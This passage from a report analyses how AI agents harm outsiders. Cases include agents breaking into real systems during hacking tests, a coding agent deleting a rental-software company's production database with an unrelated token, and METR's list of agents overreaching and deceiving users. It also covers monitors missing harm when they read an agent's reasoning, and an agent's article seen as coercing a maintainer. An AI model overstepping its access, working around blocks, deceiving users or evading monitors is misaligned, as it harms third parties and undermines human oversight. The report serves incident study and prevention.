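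How much this matters depends on the data. It matters a great deal for the company whose live database Opus 4.7 entered and for the people whose personal information Opus 4.6 read, moderately for Medicare's program files, and hardly at all for Georgia's vote totals, because they weren't secret.

The owner still has a right to decide who may use a system and on what terms. If Georgia charged a fee for its data, as any business or public body is entitled to do, the agent overrode that decision, whether or not the state was short of money. The Amazon sellers made much the same complaint when they found their goods on a site they had avoided, even though some had received extra orders because of it.

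Taken too far, though, this argument would make ordinary use of the web harmful. If every unapproved request were a harm, an agent could do almost nothing without causing one. Journalists, academics and search engines constantly collect data from websites without the owners' specific approval, and much of that work is valuable. An owner whose server answers a request has also, in some sense, agreed to it.

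A more sensible standard is whether a careful person would have realised that the owner had not meant to allow the access. A careful person would not think that a university lets the public run commands on its server, or that a health agency's reporting page is meant to display its program files. Someone who has seen a price and then finds a way to avoid paying it also knows that the owner did not mean to allow this. The map is a closer call, while using the Securities and Exchange Commission's public data would be permitted. Hacking laws may set a different standard.

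The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm was "realized, not just potential". This gives some support to counting unauthorised access as a harm in itself. But the entry's summary of the event is AI-generated, and in two of the three break-ins the models also took credentials or data, so the entry doesn't settle whether an agent causes harm if it only looks around a system it wasn't authorised to enter.

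An agent that only looks around a closed system still causes harm, though often not much. The Medicare entry led an agency to lose several days of skilled work and the confidentiality of some internal files, which is enough to take seriously. In the Georgia case, the only harm to the state may have been having to answer reporters' questions less than two weeks before an election.

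## Losses to the customers of a business whose agent failed

An agent can also harm outsiders indirectly, while acting only on its operator's own computers. If it damages a system that the operator's customers rely on, they lose a service or the records the operator kept for them.

This report excludes operators' own losses, such as Summer Yue's deleted email, because the operator chose to run the agent. A business's customers agreed to buy a service, not to let a coding agent work near their records, and most won't know there is one. They rely on the service continuing, and a failed agent can interrupt it or destroy their records. An interruption ends when the service resumes, although a customer's business can't recover the day it missed, while lost records may never be recovered.

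*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 65 deletions by agents, but a deletion alone doesn't show that a third party lost something. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. That case would count here only if there were evidence that the students had lost something too.

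### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent deleted the database that held its customers' records. The agent was Cursor, a public product made by the company Anysphere, and it was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the following steps:

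1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on the servers of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an access token to do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data.
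4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database, the live one that customers were using.
5. Railway's system carried out the request at once. The backups disappeared with the volume, because Railway stored them in the same place.

The deletion took nine seconds. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms most of this. He prints the same request and agrees that the token gave access to Crane's whole account. He adds that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

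When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as proof of what went wrong. The explanation fits the agent's actions, but a model writes such an explanation after the event, when someone has already told it that it did something terrible, and it can be wrong. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit told a user that it had deleted his database. He believed it, but later told Fortune (2025) that the agent had been wrong. The Replit case does not count as harm to a third party because it has no documented effect on anyone except that user.

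### Saturday morning at the rental firms

The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS had restored its most recent usable backup, which was three months old. Every reservation made since then was missing, as were the accounts of firms that had signed up in that time, though the payment company Stripe kept billing some of them. Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

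The software was completely down for less than 30 hours, although press reports usually give the outage as 30 hours or more, as Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) does. Crane's figure of "30+ hours" was the time between the deletion and his post about it, and by then his customers were already working again, with large gaps in their data. He doesn't say how long the full outage lasted. The records were missing for longer, until Sunday.

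*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site for every customer, even those who have not set up backups. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway therefore had a copy the whole time the firms were reconstructing their bookings by hand. Crane had publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than a day later it still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

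Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all its data back. Neither he nor Crane explains what happened to the bookings the firms took during the weekend, which somebody presumably had to merge with the restored records.

Crane is the only source for what happened at the rental counters. He doesn't say how many firms or renters were affected, or whether anyone left without a car. He was also angry and had contacted lawyers, so he had a reason to stress the damage. But a software company gains nothing by announcing that it left its customers stranded, and a firm that has lost three months of bookings will struggle on a Saturday morning. His account is believable, but the scale of the harm is unknown. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's monitor, counts the lost reservations and customer records as realised harm. The entry adds little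 evidence, because AI wrote it from press coverage and misclassified the car-rental software company under real estate.

Railway is also a third party, like the gym in Andrew Bird's case, because it neither made nor ran the agent. It had to handle a customer's emergency over a weekend and a hostile post that drew more than 6.8 million views. Like the gym, it also contributed to the damage.

### Students without a course platform

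On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code took down the platform where DataTalks.Club students hand in their work. DataTalks.Club teaches free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Alexey Grigorev, who runs it, explains how this happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his blog, alexeyondata.

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a list, called a state file, of everything it has created. He had left the list on his old computer, so when the agent ran Terraform on the new one to set up a different website, Terraform started rebuilding the whole platform. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old list to the new computer. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, which he didn't notice, so Terraform's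 list now described the real platform. The agent then proposed finishing the clean-up with "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything on the list, and he let it go ahead.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its backups were deleted along with it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, had a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restoring it took 24 hours. The platform then came back with all the homework, including more than 1.9 million rows of answers.

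Grigorev's students lost about a day of access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* lists them among those harmed, but nobody has counted them. More than 100,000 people have signed up for the courses over the years, according to Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, but only those who tried to use the platform that Friday could have noticed the outage. Students in the final modules of the data engineering course would have been worst affected, and Grigorev was already planning a rescue for them. For the older courses, he writes, the loss would have been permanent.

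Human decisions played a larger part in this deletion than at PocketOS. Grigorev saw the command before it ran, and he calls the incident his own fault. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he refused so that he could save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion still counts as an agent's action because the agent unpacked the file and ran the command. The difference hardly matters to a student, who had no part in the decision to combine the projects and no way to know about it.

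### An outage that few people noticed

In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The resulting AWS interruption lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter.

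Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, the service that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. It said no customer had contacted it about the problem, and it denied the newspaper's report of a second outage.

The two accounts of the cause are compatible. An engineer had wider permissions than intended, and the agent used them to delete something, as arguably happened with Crane's token. Amazon describes the effect more specifically than the newspaper does, and its details suggest that almost nobody outside the company was harmed. A customer who couldn't open a chart of last month's bill probably tried again the next day. That interruption of service isn't comparable to what happened to the rental firm that couldn't identify the people at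 its counter.

A much bigger AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Ordinary software has so far caused much more damage of this kind than agents have.

### How much of the loss belongs to the agent

An agent may not have caused the failure blamed on it, and the failure may not have harmed any outsider. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's shop had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) classes the outages as an AI incident that harmed users. But Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports Amazon's position that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer followed bad advice an agent had taken from an outdated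 internal wiki. If so, a person took the action, and the case does not qualify, for the same reason that a manager misjudging an agent's summary does not.

A different incident, on March 2, may have a closer link. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a forum post that repeats a Business Insider story, says that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a main contributor to wrong delivery times and nearly 120,000 lost orders. That is the largest number in this area, but the evidence that an agent did anything is the weakest, because the post doesn't say whether Q changed the shop's software itself or only suggested code to an engineer.

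Some losses are so far removed from the failure that they have little to do with the agent. A reasonable count includes only losses that someone who knew what the system was for would have expected. The agent's own guess that it was deleting test data doesn't change which losses count. The last two rows of the table are invented.

| Loss | Would someone who knew the system expect it? | Count it? |
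|---|---|---|
| A rental firm has no record of Saturday's customers | Yes, keeping those records is the purpose of the software | Yes |
| A renter waits while staff search through emails | Yes | Yes |
| A firm rebuilds a booking wrongly and double-books a car | Probably, since manual reconstruction produces mistakes | Yes, if someone documents it |
| A renter gets the car late and misses a job interview | No, it depends on plans that PocketOS could not know about | No |

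Under this test, a loss can count even when the person harmed is two steps away from the business whose agent failed. If an agent had caused the AWS outage that disrupted Venmo, the loss to a person who couldn't pay a friend would count, because a cloud company knows that other companies' apps stop working when its servers fail.

If Railway had checked its offsite backup on Friday afternoon, the rental firms would probably have opened as usual on Saturday. The disruption at their counters resulted from both the deletion and the slow recovery. The two days without records reflect Railway's response more than anything the agent did, so the size of the loss is a poor measure of how dangerous the agent was. The agent did delete the database, which no employee had done, though a business that can lose everything through one request might eventually have lost it to a careless employee.

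It also matters whether the operator could have used the backup. Crane would have been responsible for the later losses if he had had a recent copy and neglected to restore it, but he didn't know that Railway's copy existed. Railway's *Backups* page describes ordinary backups as a way to recover everything stored in a volume. Grigorev didn't know about his hidden copy either. In both cases it seems fair to count the whole interruption as an effect of the deletion, though better recovery would have shortened it.

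Both also owed their recovery partly to luck. After the PocketOS story spread, a company that runs children's science classes in Atlantic Canada asked for the same kind of data recovery on Railway's help forum, in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone at the company had erased the contents of a live database but left the volume in place. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. If Crane's agent had emptied the database instead of deleting the volume, the rental firms might not have got their bookings back.

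## What the incident records can and cannot show

The PocketOS deletion is well known because Jer Crane wrote about it and his post spread widely. If he had kept quiet, the rental firms would have remembered only a weekend of trouble with their booking software, and nobody who collects AI incidents would have heard of it. Several organisations now keep lists of such events, some with thousands of entries. The number of entries is not a reliable measure of how often agents harm outsiders, because it depends too much on how events get onto the lists.

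### From event to record

For a case to enter the collection, somebody has to notice the harm, realise that an agent caused it, and make it public. An editor or a program then has to select the case. Cases drop out at each step.

Many victims don't notice the harm. Services Australia learned about the entry into its Medicare portal from OpenAI, almost three months after it happened. A gym member who loses a place on a waiting list may assume someone made an ordinary mistake.

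Victims who do notice something may not realise that an agent was involved. Sarah Burzio saw gibberish email addresses on her Amazon orders but still took the orders for normal sales. The emails from the AI Village were easier to recognise because the agents identified themselves as AI. Agents that identify themselves are therefore more likely to appear in the records than agents that don't.

Publicity depends on who the victim is. Rob Pike, Bruce Schneier and Scott Shambaugh all had readers before an agent wrote to them or about them, whereas the Greenwich council officer who got an email about a pothole probably just dealt with it. Companies can also keep quiet about their own agents' mistakes.

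Finally, editors reject some cases. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, excludes ordinary inconvenience, so an unwanted email that wastes two minutes would probably not qualify on its own.

These losses multiply. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that agents harm outsiders 1,000 times in a month. The victims notice 200 of the harms, trace 100 to an agent and make ten public, and the collection's editors accept five. If reporters take twice as much interest in agents the next month, the collection might gain ten records instead of five, even if the number of harms stays the same.

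A developer can skip the first two steps by searching its own logs, as Anthropic did when it found the Philadelphia tip. Such searches find cases that no victim would have reported. They also make the records uneven, because only some developers search and publish what they find.

### What each collection admits

There was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), so each collection has its own rules for what counts as one.

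*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's five-question test for an incident. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that shuts itself down usually doesn't. The OECD would call the first case a hazard, so the same event can be an incident in one collection and not in another. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

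The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC) is broader because it also includes controversies, such as the backlash against Amazon's Buy for Me. The OECD's monitor groups news stories into events and labels them by harm, severity, place and the people affected. It covers hazards as well as incidents.

The newest collection, the Agent Incident Registry, covers only agents and similar systems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agent Incident Registry* that they searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. Merging the duplicates left 487 records as of September 2026. Each record needs a source that the curators have retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. The curators set aside another 52 leads that they could not support in this way. They also mark whether anyone was actually harmed. According to the registry's website, Enkrypt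 AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a researcher's demonstration that an agent could do damage is "recorded, never counted as harm".

The registry has 92 "safety failures", meaning events with no attacker, and 87 of them involved real harm. This is the closest any of the four collections comes to a count of unintended harm by agents. But the 92 include incidents with driverless vehicles and harm to an agent's own user, and the paper gives no separate figure for harm to third parties. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

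Editors must also decide how many records to create for an event. On the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, Anthropic's July disclosure of break-ins at three organisations has three records, while a single record covers what Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents did on the live internet during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The editors dated all three July records to July 30, the day of the disclosure, although Anthropic traced the earliest break-in to April. A chart of these records by date would therefore wrongly show a burst of break-ins on July 30.

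### The 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, wanted to know how the interaction between people and agents breaks down. They started with everything in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database on June 17, 2026, which came to 3,754 records, and narrowed it down:

1. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for the databases' own "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. This found 979 records.
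2. They removed 29 duplicates, leaving 950.
3. They checked each of these against its sources and excluded 255. In 135 the system was not an agent, in 52 it had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the problem had not arisen between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

That left 695. To see what the search had missed, the researchers screened 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. If the sample was typical, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those it should have found. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of categories is more reliable than the counts.

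The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure. They coded autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the system's contributions and as high if the agent acted by itself in between. One incident can appear in several rows.

| Stage | Type of failure | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
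| | People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | People can't easily pause or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| | People see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
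| | People can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| | People become dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |

The matplotlib article is in the largest group because the agent's task was to contribute code, not to write about a volunteer. The gym cancellation is an example of a result nobody could undo.

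The study's definition of an agent is much wider than the one used for the cases above. It includes companion chatbots, voice assistants and a Tesla on Autopilot, and 453 of the 695 incidents involved systems with low autonomy. The 242 incidents involving high autonomy are a better match, though not all of them would qualify.

Wang and colleagues do not give the share of incidents that harmed someone other than the user. They write that the people harmed in the high-autonomy incidents "often had no interface to the agent", but "often" could mean a quarter of the cases or most of them. They also say that neither database records who bore the harm. The AI Incident Database does have a field for harmed parties, but it doesn't distinguish users from outsiders, and editors interpret it broadly. For the Replit deletion, they list the end users of the deleted database, who have no documented loss.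 For the matplotlib article, they list Shambaugh, but also the users of matplotlib and of GitHub.

A small hand count shows how much the share of incidents that harmed outsiders depends on judgement. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists seven failures of agents and similar software among the records that the database added from February to April 2026. Three clearly harmed outsiders: the matplotlib article, the DataTalks.Club outage and the PocketOS deletion. In a fourth, a Google agent harmed only its own user by wiping their drive. The other three are arguable. Hardly anyone noticed the Amazon outage, an agent completed a coding task that a project had set aside to teach a newcomer, and a man's agent deleted family photos from his wife's computer. The share is therefore between three and six out of seven. Somebody could do the same count for the 242 high-autonomy incidents, but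 it would still cover only incidents that became public.

### METR's 44 cases and Cyera's 188

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, keeps a list of cases in which agents deliberately went against their users' intentions. It began the list for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The version in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases from three kinds of source:

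- 18 came from METR's own tests. It had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and it picked the most interesting after a quick review.
- 24 came from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post supplied three.
- Two came from participating companies, which shared them anonymously.

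METR (2026) grades each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a closed test environment. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier. Seven of the cases are about Opus 4.7, so it would be sensible to check its placements against those of a grader from another company.

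In 25 cases, METR found both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But a case that escaped all monitoring would probably not appear on the list. METR acknowledges it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

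The list is also a poor guide to third-party harm, because both scales measure the agent's conduct towards its user. An agent can badly overstep on its operator's own servers without affecting anyone else, while Amazon's agent could affect a shop by ordering the wrong item with no intent to defy anyone.

The count with the most dramatic headline comes from Halamish and Tokarev, whose figure of 65 deletions was cited earlier. They work for Cyera, a data-security company, and recommend the kinds of control that such companies sell, so their employer has a commercial interest in the findings. They collected 7,246 public incident records from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, and reviewed the results by hand. They judged 344 to be relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those an AI system had done damage with no attacker involved.

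This count comes from a vendor and is rough. The article's text lists 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, but its chart shows 69 and 10. One of its examples is a Sears customer-service system whose records were open to the public, which sounds more like a badly configured database than an agent's action. The 188 incidents are 2.6% of the 7,246 total, but that total covers AI incidents of every kind, so 2.6% is not the share of agents that cause damage or the share of agent incidents that do.

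### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's review of its hacking tests is more promising because it gives the total number of runs, so we can calculate a rate. The company looked at 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had got into a real organisation's systems, or about one run in 23,500.

This figure is uncertain even for hacking tests. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so a million runs might affect about 21 organisations rather than 43. With only six runs, anything from about 16 to 93 per million would be plausible even if the runs were independent, and the true uncertainty is wider because four of them are linked.

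In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident and a seventh run. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case as severe.

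| Cases counted | Divided by | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 | 43 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,000 | 21 |
| 7 runs | 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.8 |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | 0.015 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of almost 3,000, though they describe nearly the same break-ins. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so including them makes the rate look tiny. The denominator should arguably be much smaller, because all four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built, and the rate among that partner's misconfigured tests must have been higher than one in 23,500. When Anthropic built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful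 action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the models were told to attack and lacked the usual safeguards. The runs that went wrong each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so they are hardly comparable to a request to book a table. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to attack. That is plausible for break-ins, but the review looked for serious security incidents, not for unwanted emails, mistaken orders or false statements. The rate of all harm to outsiders in ordinary use could be lower than one in 23,500 or much higher.

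Estimating a useful rate of harm would require a random sample of ordinary tasks. If reviewers checked 3,000 tasks and found no harm to an outsider, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the sample size. To show that the rate was below one in 23,500, they would need about 70,500 tasks with no harm. Only developers and large operators have that many logs. Even they would miss some cases, because a log can show that an agent sent an email but not whether the email harmed the person who opened it.

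### Trends and rankings

The records are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, and often of how it happens. One well-documented deletion is enough to show that an agent can find a forgotten token and use it to erase a company's live database. Test designers can use the records to find harms their tests miss. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case begins with an attacker's hidden instruction. An agent could pass all of them and still erase a database without being attacked, as Crane's did.

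Trends are harder to establish. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December, which they attribute to the arrival of coding agents such as Claude Code and Devin. But both were available well before December. By then, it's probable that more people were using such agents and that more of them knew an agent's mistake was worth posting about. The number of harms has very likely risen because agents do far more than they did two years ago, but the records don't show whether agents have become more or less harmful per task.

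Editors' choices also create trends in the records. In the three months that Atherton describes, the AI Incident Database gained 109 records, many of them about older events. He had been searching news from southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed, so anyone who plotted the new records by country might wrongly conclude that AI incidents in Bulgaria had suddenly increased.

Comparisons between kinds of agent have a similar problem. Among the registry's records of generative AI systems that took an action, 8% of those about simple assistants involved real harm, against 54% for fully autonomous agents. But security researchers' findings and demonstrations, which seldom hurt anyone, make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if each group had the same mix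 of sources, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. These figures are therefore not evidence that more autonomy is more dangerous, though it may be.

The records are least reliable for ranking companies, because companies that disclose more look worse. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 24 public cases on METR's list, and METR could include only what a company had published. The AI Incident Database has three records, each with 16 press reports, for the three organisations whose systems Claude entered, as disclosed in July. It has one record, with a single report, for the three companies whose systems Google's Gemini entered. Claude did more damage, which explains some of the extra attention. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare how safe systems are without a measure of how much each system is used. Even with that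 measure, a customer who chose an agent by its record count would tend to favour companies that don't search their logs, or that search them but don't publish what they find.

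## Causes that recur across the cases

A detailed incident record can show why a particular harm happened, although such records are poor evidence about which company is safest. A thank-you email to a stranger and the deletion of a car-rental database had some causes in common. To prevent further cases, developers and operators need to know which causes they can remove and what removing them would involve.

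### Three places to look for a cause

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error back to decisions by supervisors and the airline. For an AI agent, they look for causes in three places:

- System factors are the same every time someone uses the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding.
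- Contextual factors belong to the particular job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could get.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues mean flaws visible in its behaviour, and do not assume that it thinks as a person does.

The cognitive error comes immediately before the harm, but system and contextual factors make it more likely. The PocketOS deletion shows how the three combine.

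The contextual factors are the best documented. Jer Crane's access token allowed far more than the task needed, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume and its ordinary backups. The task was narrow and routine, so a vague instruction probably didn't cause the deletion.

Three of the four kinds of cognitive error may apply. The agent may have failed to observe which system the volume belonged to. If its later explanation is right, it also drew a conclusion from too little information when it guessed that the deletion would affect only test data. It then failed to consider alternatives, such as asking Crane about the mismatched credential. It made no error in carrying out the action, since the request was correctly written and did what such a request does.

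Much less is known about the system factors. Any checks Cursor's scaffolding made did not stop the request. Public information doesn't show whether Cursor's standing instructions or Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.6 made a guess like this more likely. To find out, an investigator would need the standing instructions and the full activity log, including the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues similarly can't tell from public information whether the model in the hidden-instruction attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot mistook the attacker's commands for the user's or recognised them and complied anyway.

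The framework is a good checklist for an investigator, but its 46 possible factors are too many and too general to guide an operator. The six causes below are narrower. Each counts as a cause in a case if removing it would probably have prevented or greatly reduced the harm, so one case can have several.

### A broad goal with no rule about outsiders

The AI Village's kindness goal is the clearest example of a broad goal with missing limits. The agents were asked to be kind to many people, but the goal did not account for whether strangers wanted to hear from them. The prompts in Anthropic's hacking tests also did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. PocketOS is an exception, since its agent went wrong on a small job in a test environment.

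A written rule is easy to add, but agents may not keep following it. In September, Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. An instruction given hours earlier may therefore have little effect when the agent needs to apply it.

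Human approval before an agent contacts strangers doesn't depend on the agent remembering or obeying its instructions. If all 157 of the Village's acts of kindness were emails and a person spent one minute checking each, approval would take 2 hours 37 minutes. Recipients would lose twice that time if they spent two minutes on each email, and the people who wanted the emails sent would do the checking.

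### Access treated as permission

Several agents treated being able to do something as permission to do it. The gym agent made this mistake when it cancelled a stranger's booking, as did the PocketOS agent and the agents that used tokens from a map's settings file and from Georgia's old website. DataTalks.Club's outage had a different cause. Alexey Grigorev saw the command that deleted his platform and let the agent run it.

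One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that agents often fail to consider whether they have permission. Anthropic paused the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and asked the model whether it was authorised to enter the company's system. The model answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no authorisation. In replays without such questions, its reasoning mentioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

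The researchers then changed what the model saw before it acted. With the original version, the model accessed the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A banner forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read and didn't change anything. A note from the operator cut it to zero. So a website owner can deter some agents with a plain notice, though it seems unfair to make every owner post one.

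Narrower credentials would have stopped the PocketOS deletion whatever the model did. They take time to set up, and the agent has to stop whenever a job needs access it lacks. The hosting company also has to offer them and explain them clearly, since Crane thought his token was only for managing domains. They wouldn't have helped Georgia, whose own website gave the agent its token.

### An obstacle worked around instead of reported

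When blocked, some of the agents looked for a workaround, where an employee would usually tell somebody. After one Australian agency refused it data, OpenAI's research agent got into another agency's server. Crane's agent responded to a mismatched credential by deleting a volume. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) interprets the article about Scott Shambaugh as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which would make it a workaround too. The Philadelphia tip does not fit this pattern because nothing was blocking the agent.

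Some agents might stop if they had an acceptable way to do so. In one of the hacking incidents, an unreleased Anthropic research model looked for other targets after the practice machine it was meant to attack shut down. Anthropic replayed the incident with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in all of these replays. In replays that started later, when the model was already working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

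Agents also need a working way to abandon a task. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so eight times, but a configuration error had disabled the command.

Agents that have an easy way to quit will abandon some tasks they could have finished. That is acceptable when the alternative is breaking into a server, but it will annoy users if the agent also gives up on a slow website.

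### Evidence read in favour of carrying on

Mythos 5 saw plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but explained most of it away in its written reasoning. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1%. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%.

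An example from the AI Village involved no hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a charity's refusal as validation of its tool, which gave the agents a reason to send more emails. Mona's duplicate café orders do not fit this pattern, because the model had no record of the earlier orders to misread.

A second model can check the agent's work, but the agent's reasoning can distort that check. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor found the research model's harm only because the model had written about it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, at roughly twice the cost and probably with more false alarms.

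### No check before an act that cannot be undone

The gym cancellation, the PocketOS deletion, the Philadelphia tip and the article about Shambaugh share this cause. Amazon's mistaken orders differ because a customer confirms each purchase before the agent makes it and can usually return the goods.

The right check depends on the action. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion. The same delay on the route the agent used would have protected Crane's customers, and would have required storing deleted data for two more days. Blocking form submissions would have stopped the false tip, but it would also stop an agent from booking a table or using many search boxes, so it suits a test on random webpages much better than a personal assistant.

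Human approval is the most flexible check, but it fails if the person doesn't understand what they are approving. Grigorev, for example, approved the deletion of his own platform. A delay would have protected him from his mistake as well as the agent's.

### No way for the affected person to refuse

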